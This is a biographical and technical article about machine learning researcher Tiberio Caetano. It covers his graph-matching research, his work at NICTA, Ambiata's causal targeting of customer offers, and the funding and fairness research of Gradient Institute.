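# Tiberio Caetano: from machine learning research at NICTA to Gradient Institute

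## Education in Brazil and doctoral work on matching point patterns

Tiberio Caetano is a machine learning researcher who trained in Brazil and works in Australia. He is a co-founder and the chief scientist of Gradient Institute, an independent non-profit in Sydney that works on the ethics, safety and governance of artificial intelligence.

Caetano earned his degrees at the Universidade Federal do Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS), in southern Brazil, where he completed his doctorate on a problem in computer vision in 2004. After a short postdoctoral position in Canada, he moved to Australia and spent ten years at National ICT Australia (NICTA), a publicly funded research centre. In 2012 he co-founded Ambiata, a NICTA spin-off that built systems for making decisions about individual customers, according to Sydney Business Insights' profile *Tiberio Caetano*. Insurance Australia Group acquired Ambiata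 in 2014. Gradient Institute was founded in 2019, according to its own page, *Tiberio Caetano*.

Machine learning means building programs whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data, instead of from rules that a programmer writes by hand. A spam filter, for example, can be fitted to thousands of messages that people have already sorted, adjusting until its own sorting agrees with theirs. In his doctoral work, Caetano set the rule for judging a good match by hand, and he worked on learning it from examples only later, at NICTA. The thesis does share its mathematics, which combines graphs with probability, with the rest of the field.

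A graph is a set of points (nodes), some of which are joined by links (edges). Graph matching means finding which node of one graph corresponds to which node of another. A graphical model represents a probability distribution as a graph. Each node stands for an uncertain quantity, and the edges show which quantities depend directly on one another. For example, if rain causes falls only by wetting the pavement, the graph has an edge between rain and wet pavement and another between wet pavement and falls, but none between rain and falls. Someone who already knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about falls from knowing whether it rained. Leaving out edges reduces computation, and Caetano's doctoral work is largely about which edges one can safely leave out.

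### From Porto Alegre to Edmonton

Caetano first did research as an undergraduate, in theoretical physics, according to Sydney Business Insights, though his BSc was in electrical engineering. He received both that degree and a PhD in computer science from UFRGS, the PhD with highest distinction, according to his biography in *Graphical Models and Point Pattern Matching* (2006), by Caetano, Caelli and colleagues. He did part of the doctoral work in the Computing Science Department at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada, and then held a postdoctoral position at the Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning.

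Caetano wrote a technical report, *Graphical Models for Graph Matching* (December 2003), and a workshop paper, *An Optimal Probabilistic Graphical Model for Point Set Matching* (2004), with Terry Caelli of Alberta and Dante Barone of UFRGS. Both papers list Caetano at Alberta and UFRGS, and the workshop paper acknowledges a Canadian and a Brazilian funding agency. Brazil's research database BrCris files his thesis, *Graphical models and point set matching*, under graph matching, computer vision and Markov random fields, the kind of graphical model he used. By the time the journal article appeared in October 2006, Caetano and Caelli had both moved to NICTA in Canberra, where Caelli directed the laboratory.

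### Finding a known pattern in a larger scene

The thesis is about finding a small pattern of points, the template, within a larger set of points, the scene. The scene contains a copy of the template at the same size, which may be shifted, rotated or reflected, and the task is to match each template point to its corresponding scene point. This problem arises when a star sensor on a rocket compares the stars in view with a catalogue to work out which way the rocket is pointing. It also arises when a program compares two photographs of one object taken from slightly different positions. In practice, the points also have small random errors in their positions, called jitter.

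Shifting, turning or reflecting a pattern leaves the distances between its points unchanged, so Caetano and colleagues compared distances. Let f be a map that sends each template point i to a scene point f(i). Its cost is

U(f) = Σi Σj D(distance between template points i and j, distance between scene points f(i) and f(j))

where D measures how much two distances differ. The best match is the map with the lowest cost.

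Suppose the template has three points, with distances of 3 between points 1 and 2, 4 between 2 and 3, and 5 between 1 and 3. The scene has four points: a at (0,0), b at (3,0), c at (3,4) and e at (7,0). D is the squared difference. The table compares two possible maps.

| Template pair | Template distance | Distance if 1, 2, 3 go to a, b, c | Distance if 1, 2, 3 go to a, b, e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
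| 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Cost U(f) | | 0 | 8 |

The second map turns a distance of 5 into 7. The squared difference is 4, and the double sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, which gives 8.

With three template points and four scene points there are 4³ = 64 maps, and a computer can try them all. With 10 template points and 30 scene points there are 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion. There is no obvious way to break the search into parts, because the sum runs over every pair, so the best place for one point depends on where all the others go. In its general form this is the quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-complete, and no known method solves it in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows.

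Caetano and colleagues restated the search in terms of a graphical model. Each template point becomes a random variable whose possible values are the scene points, and a map f gets a probability proportional to exp(−U(f)), so the map with the lowest U(f) is the most probable. In the example, the correct map is about 3,000 times as probable as the one with U(f) = 8. The problem is no easier in this form, since every node still has an edge to every other node, but researchers can now use the extensive theory on which edges can be deleted to decide which distances can be ignored.

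### Which distances are redundant

An early form of the answer appears in the 2003 report, in which Caetano and colleagues matched straight line segments in images. The angle between segments A and C follows from the angle between A and B and the angle between B and C, so storing it adds no information. Many of the relations in a fully connected graph are redundant in this way.

One cannot delete edges at random, though. Without the distance between points 1 and 3, both maps in the example above would have an error of 0, so the program could not distinguish the right one from the wrong one.

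The 2004 workshop paper and the 2006 journal article give the rule that distances to three reference points determine a point's position in a plane, provided the reference points do not lie on one line. Two distances are not enough, since a point 5 away from a and 4 away from b could be at (3,4) or at its mirror image, (3,−4). Measuring its distance from e does not help, because e lies on the same line as a and b and is equally far from both candidates. A reference point off the line, say at (0,4), distinguishes the two because it is 3 away from the first and about 8.5 away from the second.

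The method joins three template points that are not in line to one another, then joins every other template point to those three only. The resulting graph is an example of a 3-tree. It keeps 3T − 6 of the T(T − 1)/2 distances in a template of T points, which is 84 of 435 for 30 points. With four points it keeps all six distances, so the saving begins at five points.

When there is no jitter, leaving out some distances loses nothing. The correct map reproduces every distance, so it has cost 0 on the distances kept. Since costs are never negative, the program's answer must also have cost 0 on them, which means they agree exactly between the template and the matched scene points. The kept distances determine the omitted ones, so those agree too, and the full cost U(f) is 0.

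Deleting the edges makes the search tractable because, once the three reference points are placed in the scene, the remaining template points can be matched independently. A scene of S points offers S³ placements for the three references, and for each placement, each remaining template point is matched to the best of the S scene points. The work therefore grows as T × S⁴, which is about 8 million for a 10-point template in a 30-point scene, compared with 590 trillion possible maps. The paper uses the junction tree algorithm, a standard exact method for graphical models. Its running time depends on the size of the largest clique, the largest set of nodes that all have edges to one another. Here that set is the three reference points plus one other, so the exponent is four regardless of the template's size.

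Caetano and colleagues acknowledged that fast, exact methods already existed for matching points without jitter, but those methods do not work on noisy points. They claimed theirs was the first algorithm that has a guarantee in the exact case and can also run on noisy data.

### What happens under noise

The guarantee no longer holds with jitter, because no map reproduces the distances exactly and the map that scores best on 84 distances may not score best on all 435. The choice of reference points also begins to affect the result. Caetano and colleagues picked theirs at random and left a principled way of choosing them as an open problem. They measured the effect by matching 100 pairs of 20-point patterns, using 100 different 3-trees for each pair. The standard error of the fraction of correct matches rose from 0 without jitter to 0.011 at the highest jitter level. If this is the standard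 error of an average over 100 trees, the spread between individual trees is ten times larger, or about 11 percentage points.

Another weakness is that the model can match two template points to the same scene point. It can prevent this only when the two points share an edge, and the authors could not see how to overcome this limitation.

The 2006 article therefore tests the method on noisy points, comparing it with three established techniques that use every distance but search only approximately for the best match. Spectral matching compares the eigenvectors of two tables of distances. Relaxation labelling starts with a probability for each pairing and repeatedly revises it according to how well neighbouring pairings agree. Graduated assignment starts with fractional matches and gradually hardens them into definite ones. The test patterns were random points in a unit square, with jitter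 of up to 4/256 of its side, and each result is an average over 300 trials.

When the template and scene had the same number of points, the new method performed best at low jitter and graduated assignment at moderate to high jitter. When a 10-point template was matched against scenes of up to 35 points, the accuracy of the older methods fell sharply, while that of the new method barely changed, even at high jitter. Results on photographs were similar. The photographs were 111 frames of a moving toy house, each with 30 landmarks marked by hand, and the matched frames were 10 to 100 apart. The new method's advantage was clear when 15 landmarks were matched against 30, but mostly disappeared when 30 were matched against 30 in frames that were far apart.

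The evidence for equal-sized patterns is weaker than the article suggests. The article reports that the method beat relaxation labelling throughout the synthetic tests, but Caetano and Caelli (2006), in *Approximating the problem, not the solution*, found no improvement when the two sets were the same size. That may be partly because they ran relaxation labelling for 200 iterations, far more than was usual. The two papers' results agree for small templates in large scenes, which is the harder and more useful case.

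Caetano and Caelli also tested sparser graphs. A 2-tree, in which each new point has edges to only two others, keeps 57 of the 435 distances in a 30-point template. It lacks the 3-tree's guarantee, but it was generally only slightly less accurate and reduces the computation by a factor of S. A 1-tree keeps just 29 distances. It still beat the spectral method at low jitter, but its accuracy fell sharply when jitter was high. The paper's title describes the strategy of solving a simplified problem exactly instead of solving the full problem approximately.

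### Faster versions

The method's main practical drawback was its fourth-power growth in running time. In the 2006 tests, it took about twice as long as relaxation labelling on 40 points, and four times as long as graduated assignment. McAuley, Caetano and Barbosa (2007) reported in *Graph rigidity, Cyclic Belief Propagation and Point Pattern Matching* that a later implementation needed 3 seconds for a scene of 10 points and 1,031 seconds for one of 40.

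They replaced the 3-tree with a graph that arranges the template points in a ring, in any order, and joins each one to its neighbours and to its neighbours' neighbours. Provided that no three points lie on a line, the distances between joined points still determine all the others. The largest clique has three nodes instead of four, which reduces the computation to T × S³ per pass. However, the cliques form a loop, so the program has to send information round it repeatedly until the answer settles. McAuley and colleagues proved that without jitter it settles on the correct match. In their tests, about five passes were usually enough, the running time fell by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy on synthetic data was indistinguishable from that of the 3-tree.

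Two years later, in *Faster graphical models for point-pattern matching*, Caetano and McAuley (2009) also removed the repetition. They returned to the mirror-image ambiguity, in which two distances leave a point with two possible positions, one on each side of a line. If the correct side is known, the third distance is unnecessary. They therefore added a yes-or-no variable to the model, recording whether the scene contains the template or its reflection. This keeps the work at T × S³ and needs only one pass. Applied strictly, the side test is fragile, because a small error can flip a very thin triangle. On the toy house, the strict test did worse than the earlier methods for frames close together and better for frames far apart. Replacing it with a graded penalty made accuracy level with the earlier methods again.

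## Machine learning research at NICTA and the Australian National University

The Australian government set up NICTA in 2002 as a national research centre for information and communications technology. It was a not-for-profit company, independent of the universities but closely tied to them. Its role was to do research, commercialise it and train doctoral students. *AI @ NICTA* (Barnes, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2012), a survey that Caetano co-wrote, reports that NICTA had about 700 staff and PhD students in five laboratories across Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Brisbane.

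The Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra was one of NICTA's three member universities, which lent NICTA many of their own staff. Most of NICTA's other researchers held adjunct posts, which are university affiliations for people whose main job is elsewhere. They could teach courses and supervise PhD students through these posts. According to Gradient Institute, Caetano held adjunct posts at ANU, the University of New South Wales and the University of Sydney, and he is now an honorary professor at ANU. He spent his ten years at NICTA in the machine learning group, as a researcher, research leader and group manager. The institute gives no dates, but his papers list NICTA as his affiliation in both 2006 and 2014.

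One of the group's main subjects was structured prediction, which means predicting something with many interdependent parts, such as a complete match between two graphs, instead of a single label. Much of Caetano's own work was in this area. His dblp bibliography page lists ten papers at NIPS (now NeurIPS) and five at ICML, two of the field's main conferences, between 2006 and 2014.

### Learning what makes a good match

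Like most researchers on graph matching, Caetano had so far set the score by hand and worked on finding the best match. Caetano, McAuley and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Graph Matching*, turned to the score itself, and asked how to choose it so that the best-scoring match is the one a person would pick. (A short version came out in 2007 and the journal article in 2009. The online copy bears the date 2013.)

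They argued that the right match can depend on where the images come from. A person might match the same two graphs differently if they came from a photographer's collection rather than a surveillance camera in an airport lounge, but a fixed score would give the same match in both cases. Describing the relevant conditions explicitly would be impractical, so people match some pairs of images from the source in question, and the program fits its score to their answers.

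The program describes each point by 60 numbers, called Shape Context features. It divides the area around the point into 12 directions and 5 distance bands, and records how the other points fall into the 60 resulting cells. To compare points from two images, it squares the difference in each of the 60 numbers and makes the result negative, so that closer matches give higher values.

The score of a pairing is the sum of these 60 values, each multiplied by a weight, and the score of a match is the sum of its pairings' scores. One version of the method also joins the points of each image into a mesh of triangles, counts the edges in one image that the match maps to edges in the other, and multiplies that count by one more weight. Learning means finding good weights.

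A small example with two features shows what the weights do. Point 1 has the values 2 and 5, candidate a has 2 and 3, and candidate b has 3 and 5.

| Pairing | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with a | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 with b | −1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |

With equal weights, the program matches point 1 with b. If a person matched it with a instead, the first feature evidently matters more in images of this kind, and raising its weight to 5 makes the program choose a too.

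The loss measures how bad a wrong match is. It is normally the fraction of points matched wrongly, so 12 errors in 30 points give a loss of 0.4. Where only a few points in a crowded scene matter, Caetano and his co-authors used the average distance between the chosen point and the correct one, as a fraction of the image's width, so a near miss adds less to the loss than a distant one.

**Convex quadratic program.** Ideally, one would choose the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training pairs. That is hard to do directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the chosen match as it was, and then at some point the loss jumps. An optimiser has no slope to follow. Caetano and colleagues therefore minimised a quantity that can never be smaller than the loss. For each training pair n and every possible match y, they required that

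score of the correct match − score of y ≥ loss of y − ξn

where ξn, the slack, is the amount by which pair n may fall short. The worse a wrong match is, the further the correct one has to outscore it. The program minimises the average slack plus a penalty on large weights, which keeps it from fitting accidents of the training pairs.

The match y that the program chooses scores at least as high as the correct match, so the left-hand side is zero or negative, and the slack ξn must be at least the loss of y. In the example, choosing b gets the only point wrong, a loss of 1. Equal weights give −3 on the left, so the slack has to be 4. Weights of 5 and 1 give exactly 1 on the left, so no slack is needed. Since the penalty is quadratic and the constraints are linear, the problem is convex, and an optimiser that keeps reducing the objective will reach the minimum.

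The program fits the weights by column generation, because there is one constraint for every possible match and 30 points can be matched one-to-one with 30 others in about 2.7 × 10³² ways. It starts with no constraints, fits the weights, adds the constraint that those weights violate most, and fits again. It repeats this until the solution is within a set tolerance of the best one.

Finding the most violated constraint is a matching problem with the loss added to the score. Without the edge term, it is a linear assignment problem, in which each pairing contributes separately to the score. Known algorithms solve this exactly in time that grows with the cube of the number of points. With the edge term, it is again a quadratic assignment problem, so Caetano and colleagues used graduated assignment, one of the approximate methods from the doctoral comparisons. This method can miss the most violated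 constraint, so the guarantee of reaching the best weights no longer holds.

### Error rates with and without learning

Caetano and colleagues tested the method on three sets of images. The first was the toy house from the doctoral work. The second was a 108-frame video of a person's face, in which a corner detector found up to 200 points per frame and the task was to locate 11 of them. The third was 78 side-on photographs of touring bicycles, in which the program had to find six points on the bicycle's frame, always starting from the same template. All the figures below are for linear assignment.

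| Images | Measure of error | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, frames 3 and 93 | Points matched wrongly | 12 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Face, frames 7 and 97 | Distance as a fraction of image width | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| Bicycles, test set | Distance as a fraction of image width | 0.101 | 0.062 |
| Bicycles, validation set | Distance as a fraction of image width | 0.040 | 0.040 |

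The bicycle test set gives the most reliable of these numbers because they are averages over many images, with standard errors of 0.005 and 0.004. Learning reduced the error there by nearly 40%. On the validation set, which the researchers used to choose the size of the penalty on the weights, the error was already low and learning made no difference. The house and face rows each show a single illustrative pair, but the paper also plots averages for both sets. In those averages, learning reduced the error at every distance between face frames and improved both linear and graduated assignment on the house.

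Caetano and colleagues also used the house images to test linear assignment against graduated assignment with the edge term and bistochastic normalisation, a rescaling of the scores that other researchers had published in 2006. They considered this more elaborate method the state of the art. When the images were 90 frames apart, linear assignment with learned weights made fewer errors than the elaborate method without learning and was about a thousand times faster. The two methods were closer over the whole range of separations. Caetano and colleagues wrote "outperforms" in the abstract but "performs similarly" in the conclusion, which is the safer reading.

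Learning also improved graduated assignment. Before learning, adding the edge term made matching worse than using the points alone, probably because nobody had tuned the two parts of the score to each other. Learning gave the edge term a very high weight.

The house test is fairly easy. At 90 frames apart, a 111-frame sequence yields only 21 pairs to divide among training, validation and testing, and neighbouring frames look much alike. The test reasonably imitates a fixed surveillance camera, one of the intended uses, but it does not show that weights learned on one kind of image work on another. The features are also less flexible than the distances in Caetano's thesis. They tolerate only a little rotation and no reflection, so the researchers left out bicycles photographed at an angle and flipped some of the others to face the same way.

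### How neural networks changed graph matching

*Learning Graph Matching* belongs to an earlier period of the field. Its program learned how much weight to give each of 60 features, but people had designed the features and a standard algorithm did the matching. Neural networks can learn the features, the weights and the matching.

Wang, Yan and Yang (2019) built such a system in *Neural Graph Matching Network*. One network turns the raw images into features, and another layer learns how to compare them. The system then builds a new graph whose nodes are candidate pairings, such as "point 1 with point a", and whose edges record how well two pairings fit together. A second network classifies each candidate as right or wrong. Sinkhorn's method, which graduated assignment already used, rescales the table of scores until each row and column sums to one. During training, the system compares the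 result with the correct match and adjusts all the layers together. The matching part can also run without images, and on benchmark quadratic assignment problems Wang and colleagues found it competitive with conventional solvers, sometimes better, and notably faster.

Researchers still develop graph matching methods without neural networks. In *Graph matching based on similarities in structure and attributes*, Candelier (2024) presented one that repeatedly updates the similarity of nodes from that of their edges, and the similarity of edges from that of their nodes. The user specifies how unreliable each attribute of the graph is. Caetano and colleagues had wanted to learn a similar decision from examples, but Candelier's method needs no pairs matched by hand.

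### Inference, networks and optimisation

At NICTA, Caetano also worked on speeding up the underlying computations. In 2011, he and McAuley published algorithms for finding the most probable combination of values in a graphical model, the same kind of computation that his doctoral method used to find a match. The usual algorithms always do as much work as the worst possible input would require. According to Barnes and colleagues, the new ones give the same exact answer in less time on average, provided that the data satisfy a reasonable assumption about their distribution. The researchers measured substantial speed-ups in cleaning up noisy text, tracking movement between video frames and protein design.

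In 2012 Caetano and Aaron Defazio, a doctoral student, published a method for learning which edges a graphical model should have when the network is scale-free, meaning that a few nodes have very many edges and most have few. As in *Learning Graph Matching*, they restated the task as a convex problem.

Caetano also worked with Defazio on optimisation, a step that most machine learning shares. Fitting a model usually means minimising a sum with one term for each data point. Stochastic gradient descent, the common method, adjusts the model using a single term at a time. Each adjustment takes little computation but is noisy, and the method needs careful tuning. *Finito* (Defazio, Caetano and Domke, 2014) proposed a method that also uses one term at a time but stores some information about each data point. On strongly convex problems, which have one well-curved valley, its error shrinks by a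 constant factor from step to step, while that of stochastic gradient descent does not. For sums with enough terms, Defazio and colleagues derived a convergence rate four times faster than that of existing methods of this kind. The rate is theoretical, so a program using Finito will not necessarily finish in a quarter of the time.

### Doctoral students

At least two ANU theses name Caetano as supervisor. One is by James Petterson, who returned to academia after a decade in industry and came to NICTA in 2008. His *Structured Learning for Information Retrieval* (2011) applies structured prediction to searching and sorting large collections. One problem is to attach several tags to an image at once when the tags depend on each other, since pictures of bicycles, for example, often contain people. Another is to rank documents by their relevance to a query. One chapter treats ranking and graph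 matching together and develops a 2009 paper by Petterson, Caetano and two colleagues.

The other student was Defazio, whose NICTA scholarship helped pay for a doctorate on optimisation. *New Optimisation Methods for Machine Learning* (Defazio, 2014) covers Finito and SAGA, a related algorithm that came out of a visit to the French institute INRIA. According to the speaker's biography at ICCOPT 2025, an optimisation conference, Defazio later became a research scientist at Meta and is known for SAGA. Julian McAuley was Caetano's most frequent co-author in these years, but joint papers do not show whether one supervised the other.

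Published counts of Caetano's students differ because they cover different groups. He had "graduated 10 PhD students", according to the OECD's profile of him as Gradient Institute's chief scientist. According to a newer Gradient Institute biography, he supervised over 20 "PhD and honours students". The second count includes honours students, who in Australia do a research project in an extra undergraduate year. It may also include doctoral students who had not finished or whom he supervised jointly.

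NICTA ended in 2015, the year before its federal funding was due to run out. On 28 August, ministers announced that its researchers would join those of CSIRO, the national science agency, in a new body called Data61 (CSIRO, 2015). By then Caetano had co-founded Ambiata.

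## Automated decisions at Ambiata and the founding of Gradient Institute

Ambiata grew out of a project for the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank. A NICTA team under senior researcher Rami Mukhtar worked with the bank for two years, according to Riley's *Tapping the NICTA talent pool*. About 15 NICTA staff spent time at the bank's offices during 18 months of development, according to iTnews' *NICTA and CommBank team up for data project*. Their system combined the bank's records with public data, including social media and weather. The bank could use it to learn of a concert in an area without cash machines and send a mobile branch, or to see that people in one postcode usually holidayed in Fiji and offer them suitable travel insurance.

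Mukhtar told Riley that even the best research team can't make progress without data, so winning a partner's trust was essential. He became chief executive of Ambiata, then a wholly owned subsidiary of NICTA. Ambiata started as a consultancy, and Mukhtar hoped to add products within 18 months, according to iTnews' *Aussie firm touts data science as a service*.

Sources disagree about when Caetano and his colleagues founded Ambiata. Sydney Business Insights and the notes to *Data Ethics* (Information Innovation @ UTS, 2019), a talk he gave in Sydney, give 2012, while an older biography from Gradient Institute gives 2013. Ambiata took shape inside NICTA, so it may not have had a clear starting date.

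Insurance Australia Group's (IAG's) *Annual Report 2015* lists Ambiata among the businesses that IAG bought in the year to 30 June 2015. The sale is usually dated to 2014, which fits if it took place in the second half of that year. IAG paid $28 million for Ambiata and two other businesses together, and the report does not give separate prices. Julie Batch, IAG's chief customer officer, told Insurance Business that IAG had acquired the company from NICTA, which suggests that Ambiata spent little or no time as an independent business.

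### Why predicting a purchase is not enough

As Ambiata's chief scientist, Caetano led the design of algorithms that set prices and credit scores and chose advertisements and product options. The algorithms affected millions of consumers, according to Gradient Institute.

When a company chooses who gets an offer, it cares about the offer's causal effect, which is the difference it makes to sales compared with not sending it. Predicting who is most likely to buy doesn't measure this effect, because many of those people would have bought anyway. The following example is invented.

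| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy with the offer | 30% | 12% |
| Customers who buy without it | 29% | 4% |
| Sales per 1,000 offers | 300 | 120 |
| Sales to the same 1,000 customers without offers | 290 | 40 |
| Extra sales | 10 | 80 |

A model that predicts purchases would pick group A, but offers to group B produce eight times as many extra sales. The cost per extra sale differs even more. If the offer is a $10 discount, the company gives up $3,000 in group A to gain 10 sales, or $300 each, and $1,200 in group B to gain 80, or $15 each.

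To find these numbers, the company first chooses at random which customers in each group receive the offer. Past records can be misleading because, if staff sent offers mainly to people who were already looking at the product, recipients would buy more often even if the offer had no effect. Random choice makes the customers who receive the offer and those who don't alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded.

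Next, the company subtracts one purchase rate from the other in each group. How much chance affects the result depends on the size of the trial. If 1,000 customers in each group receive the offer and 1,000 don't, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points in group A and 1.2 in group B. The trial would clearly detect the 8-point effect in B but could not distinguish the 1-point effect in A from zero. The company would need over 16,000 customers with the offer and as many without it for the effect in A to be twice its standard error. It can still choose B after the smaller trial, because the 7-point gap between the two effects is about three standard errors.

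Finally, the company targets the groups where the extra sales are worth the cost. It can keep withholding the offer from a few randomly chosen customers to check whether the effect lasts.

The company can never observe the same customer both with and without the offer at the same time, so it can only estimate an average effect for similar people. Smaller groups allow more personalized decisions but make each estimate noisier. Uplift models, which estimate the effect from many customer characteristics at once, involve the same trade-off.

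Prediction is still useful here, because a model fitted to the trial's results could predict each customer's chance of buying with and without the offer. The difference would be the causal effect. *Are predictive models enough?* (2026), a post on the statistics blog notstatschat, finds some merit in the view that good predictive models are all one needs, but adds that causal theory helps people decide which variables they need but do not have. Here the essential variable is whether the customer received the offer, and random assignment makes it informative.

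### Experiments with real customers

A promotional trade profile from 2017, APAC CIOOutlook's *Ambiata*, describes the company's work for one of Australia's two largest grocery retailers. The retailer had been emailing the same long list of promotions to every member of its loyalty scheme. Ambiata used daily sales data to make a personal catalogue for each member, and kept a small percentage of customers as a control group without personalisation. The profile reports "millions of dollars of sales uplift" but gives no exact figure, margin of error or cost. A control group of this kind measures the overall value of personalisation but does not show which customers responded to it.

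Ambiata later built a system for NRMA Insurance, one of IAG's brands, that learned from customers as it ran. *AI drives customer and business benefits for NRMA Insurance*, an Ambiata case study from after Caetano had moved to Gradient Institute, describes the system. When someone asked for a car insurance quote, it recommended monthly or annual payment, and cover for either an agreed value or the car's market value. It used a contextual bandit, an algorithm that increasingly shows each kind of customer the option that has worked best for similar people, while still trying the others occasionally. Fewer customers see the worse option while the algorithm is learning than in a fixed trial.

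Ambiata reported that the share of quotes leading to a purchase rose by more than 10% over six months. The case study describes no control group for that figure, so other changes in the market may have contributed. The algorithm also aimed to increase purchases, which are an imperfect guide to whether a policy suits the customer. According to the case study, the average policy has 25,669 words of explanation and disclosure, and most customers read just 15% of them before buying, so many would not notice an unsuitable recommendation. Ambiata did give NRMA's staff dashboards for checking that recommendations were fair.

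Pricing raises a similar problem. Batch said that buying Ambiata had led IAG to a completely different approach to pricing, with "very significant pricing benefits". An insurer could use the same kind of experiment to find customers who would stay after a price rise and then charge them more, though Batch did not say that IAG did this. Even an accurate experiment would not show whether the higher price was fair.

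### Caetano on ethics, and the new institute

Caetano discussed this distinction in *The Ethics of Machine Learning*, an Actuaries Institute podcast of 4 September 2018, while he was still at Ambiata. He divided ethics into the valuation problem of deciding how desirable a given state of the world is, and the causation problem of working out which actions would bring it about. In the invented example, a trial solves the causation problem by showing that offers to group B lead to 80 extra sales. Deciding whether those 80 people are better off for having bought the product is part of the valuation problem.

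He also wanted people to keep knowledge separate from action, according to the Actuaries Institute. He urged his listeners to "get to know what actually is good for people and start behaving accordingly." His interviewer, Anthony Tockar, said actuaries sometimes argue for weaker models because they are less likely to lead to adverse decisions. Tockar was uneasy with this argument because a weaker model may also leave out knowledge that would improve a decision. Under Caetano's distinction, an insurer can know that a customer's birthplace predicts claims and still decide not to use it to set the premium.

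This view depends heavily on causal knowledge. Sydney Business Insights describes Caetano as believing that a more ethical world requires a deeper understanding of how actions affect wellbeing. Effects on wellbeing would be harder to measure than sales. A company can count purchases within days, but an insurance policy's effect on someone's life may take years to appear, and people disagree about what wellbeing is.

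IAG, Data61 and the University of Sydney announced Gradient Institute on 13 December 2018. Bill Simpson-Young, previously director of engineering and design at Data61, became chief executive, and Caetano was to direct research as chief scientist, according to CSIRO (2018). The institute dates its formation to 2019, probably because its work began in earnest after the announcement. It started with about ten mathematicians and machine learning experts, who planned to do research, train people and release free tools for building ethical AI systems.

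According to a report on Gradient Institute's site, Simpson-Young warned at the launch that intuitive remedies for bias can backfire. For example, removing gender from a recruitment model can make outcomes much worse for women. This could happen if career breaks predict poor performance among men but not among women, who more often take them to raise children. A model given each applicant's gender can account for this difference. Without that information, it would mark down everyone who has taken a break, most of whom are women.

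### IAG's money and the institute's independence

The announcement called the institute independent, but its founders had close ties to Ambiata. IAG owned Ambiata, described itself as the institute's lead partner and hoped to be an early adopter of the institute's tools. It was then using AI to calculate premiums, according to iTnews' *IAG teams up with Data61, USyd over AI ethics institute*. Data61 was the successor to NICTA, Ambiata's first owner, and Caetano came from Ambiata. Ambiata later advertised its "partnership with the Gradient Institute" to clients as a way to have their systems reviewed for bias.

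IAG still supports Gradient Institute. In its *2025 Impact Report*, the institute acknowledges "significant financial grant support" from IAG since its founding and says this support underpins its ability to do independent research. IAG and the University of Sydney are its foundation members. The institute has also received money from the Australian government and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and a donation from Cadent, an ethical technology studio. It advises IAG and the Commonwealth Bank on using AI responsibly, and works with IAG and two universities on a research project about socially responsible insurance.

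Gradient Institute claims in *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit* that it answers only to its mission, not to commercial or political interests. It is a registered charity with no shareholders and sells no AI products, which supports the claim. Its financial independence is harder to judge. The impact report does not say how much IAG gives or what share of the budget that covers, so outsiders cannot tell how badly the institute would suffer if IAG withdrew.

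None of these ties shows that IAG has influenced the institute's findings. The potential conflict is greatest in work on insurance, where IAG is a funder, client and research partner and also has an interest in the conclusions. Readers have more reason to look for outside review of that work than of other work, such as the institute's guides for charities.

### Fairness as a penalty in training

*Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (Steinberg, Reid and colleagues, 2020), an early example of the institute's technical work, dealt with fairness in predicting numbers, such as risk scores or insurance premiums. Most earlier research on fair algorithms had concerned yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, where one can compare groups by counting. The paper considered three definitions of fairness between groups. All six authors, including Caetano,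 worked at Gradient Institute.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Independence | The score carries no information about a person's group |
| Separation | Among people with the same actual outcome, the score carries no information about their group |
| Sufficiency | Among people with the same score, the actual outcome carries no information about their group |

Steinberg and colleagues used mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, to measure how far a model falls short of independence. They divided it by the initial uncertainty about the group, which gives a scale from 0, where the score gives no information about the group, to 1, where it determines the group completely.

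Calculating mutual information exactly is slow, so they approximated it by training a second program, a classifier, to guess each person's group from the score:

I(S; A) ≈ (1/n) Σi log [ρ(ai | si) / p(ai)]

Here n is the number of people, ρ(ai | si) is the probability the classifier assigns to person i's actual group given the score si, and p(ai) is that group's share of the data. If two groups are equally large and the classifier can do no better than 50%, every term is log 1 and the measure is 0. If the classifier is 80% confident each time and right 80% of the time, the measure is about 0.28 after dividing by the initial uncertainty. The other two criteria use similar formulas that also include the actual outcome.

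The model then learns by minimising

prediction error + λ × size of the weights + γ × unfairness

The first two terms are standard, and Caetano's method for learning graph matching had also penalised large weights. The third is the fairness penalty, which has no effect when γ is 0. As γ rises, the model's score becomes fairer but its errors grow.

Each time the model's weights change, its scores change and the classifier needs refitting. The researchers therefore chose a least-squares classifier, which they could fit with a single formula rather than a repeated search. The time this takes grows in proportion to the amount of data. With the penalties that Berk and colleagues proposed in 2017, it grows with the square of the amount of data, so ten times as much data takes about a hundred times as long.

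Satisfying independence can require some loss of accuracy, even from a perfect model. Suppose, in another invented example, that the true outcomes are 30 and 50 for two people in one group, and 50 and 70 for two people in another. Exact predictions would violate independence, because a prediction of 30 would identify someone as a member of the first group and a prediction of 70 as a member of the second. The most accurate predictions that satisfy independence are 40 and 60 in each group, which are wrong by 10 for everyone. R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, falls from 1 to 0.5. Exact predictions satisfy separation and sufficiency, so the choice of criterion can matter as much as the strength of the penalty.

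Steinberg and colleagues tested the method on two American datasets, using a simple linear model. They first used census data to predict the number of reported violent crimes in 1,994 communities, with majority-Black communities as the protected group. They then predicted the grades of 5,000 law students, drawn at random from more than 20,000, with race as the protected attribute. They plotted R² against unfairness to show the loss of accuracy, but gave no single figure for it. The trade-off between accuracy and fairness was comparable to that of the rival penalties, so the main gain was speed.

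The results also depended on the classifier. On the crime data, a version limited to straight-line relationships performed badly because it inaccurately estimated how much the scores revealed. A version that allowed for curved relationships did best. The researchers left sufficiency out of the comparison because the ordinary models already satisfied it, so they tested the penalty on real data for only two of the three criteria.

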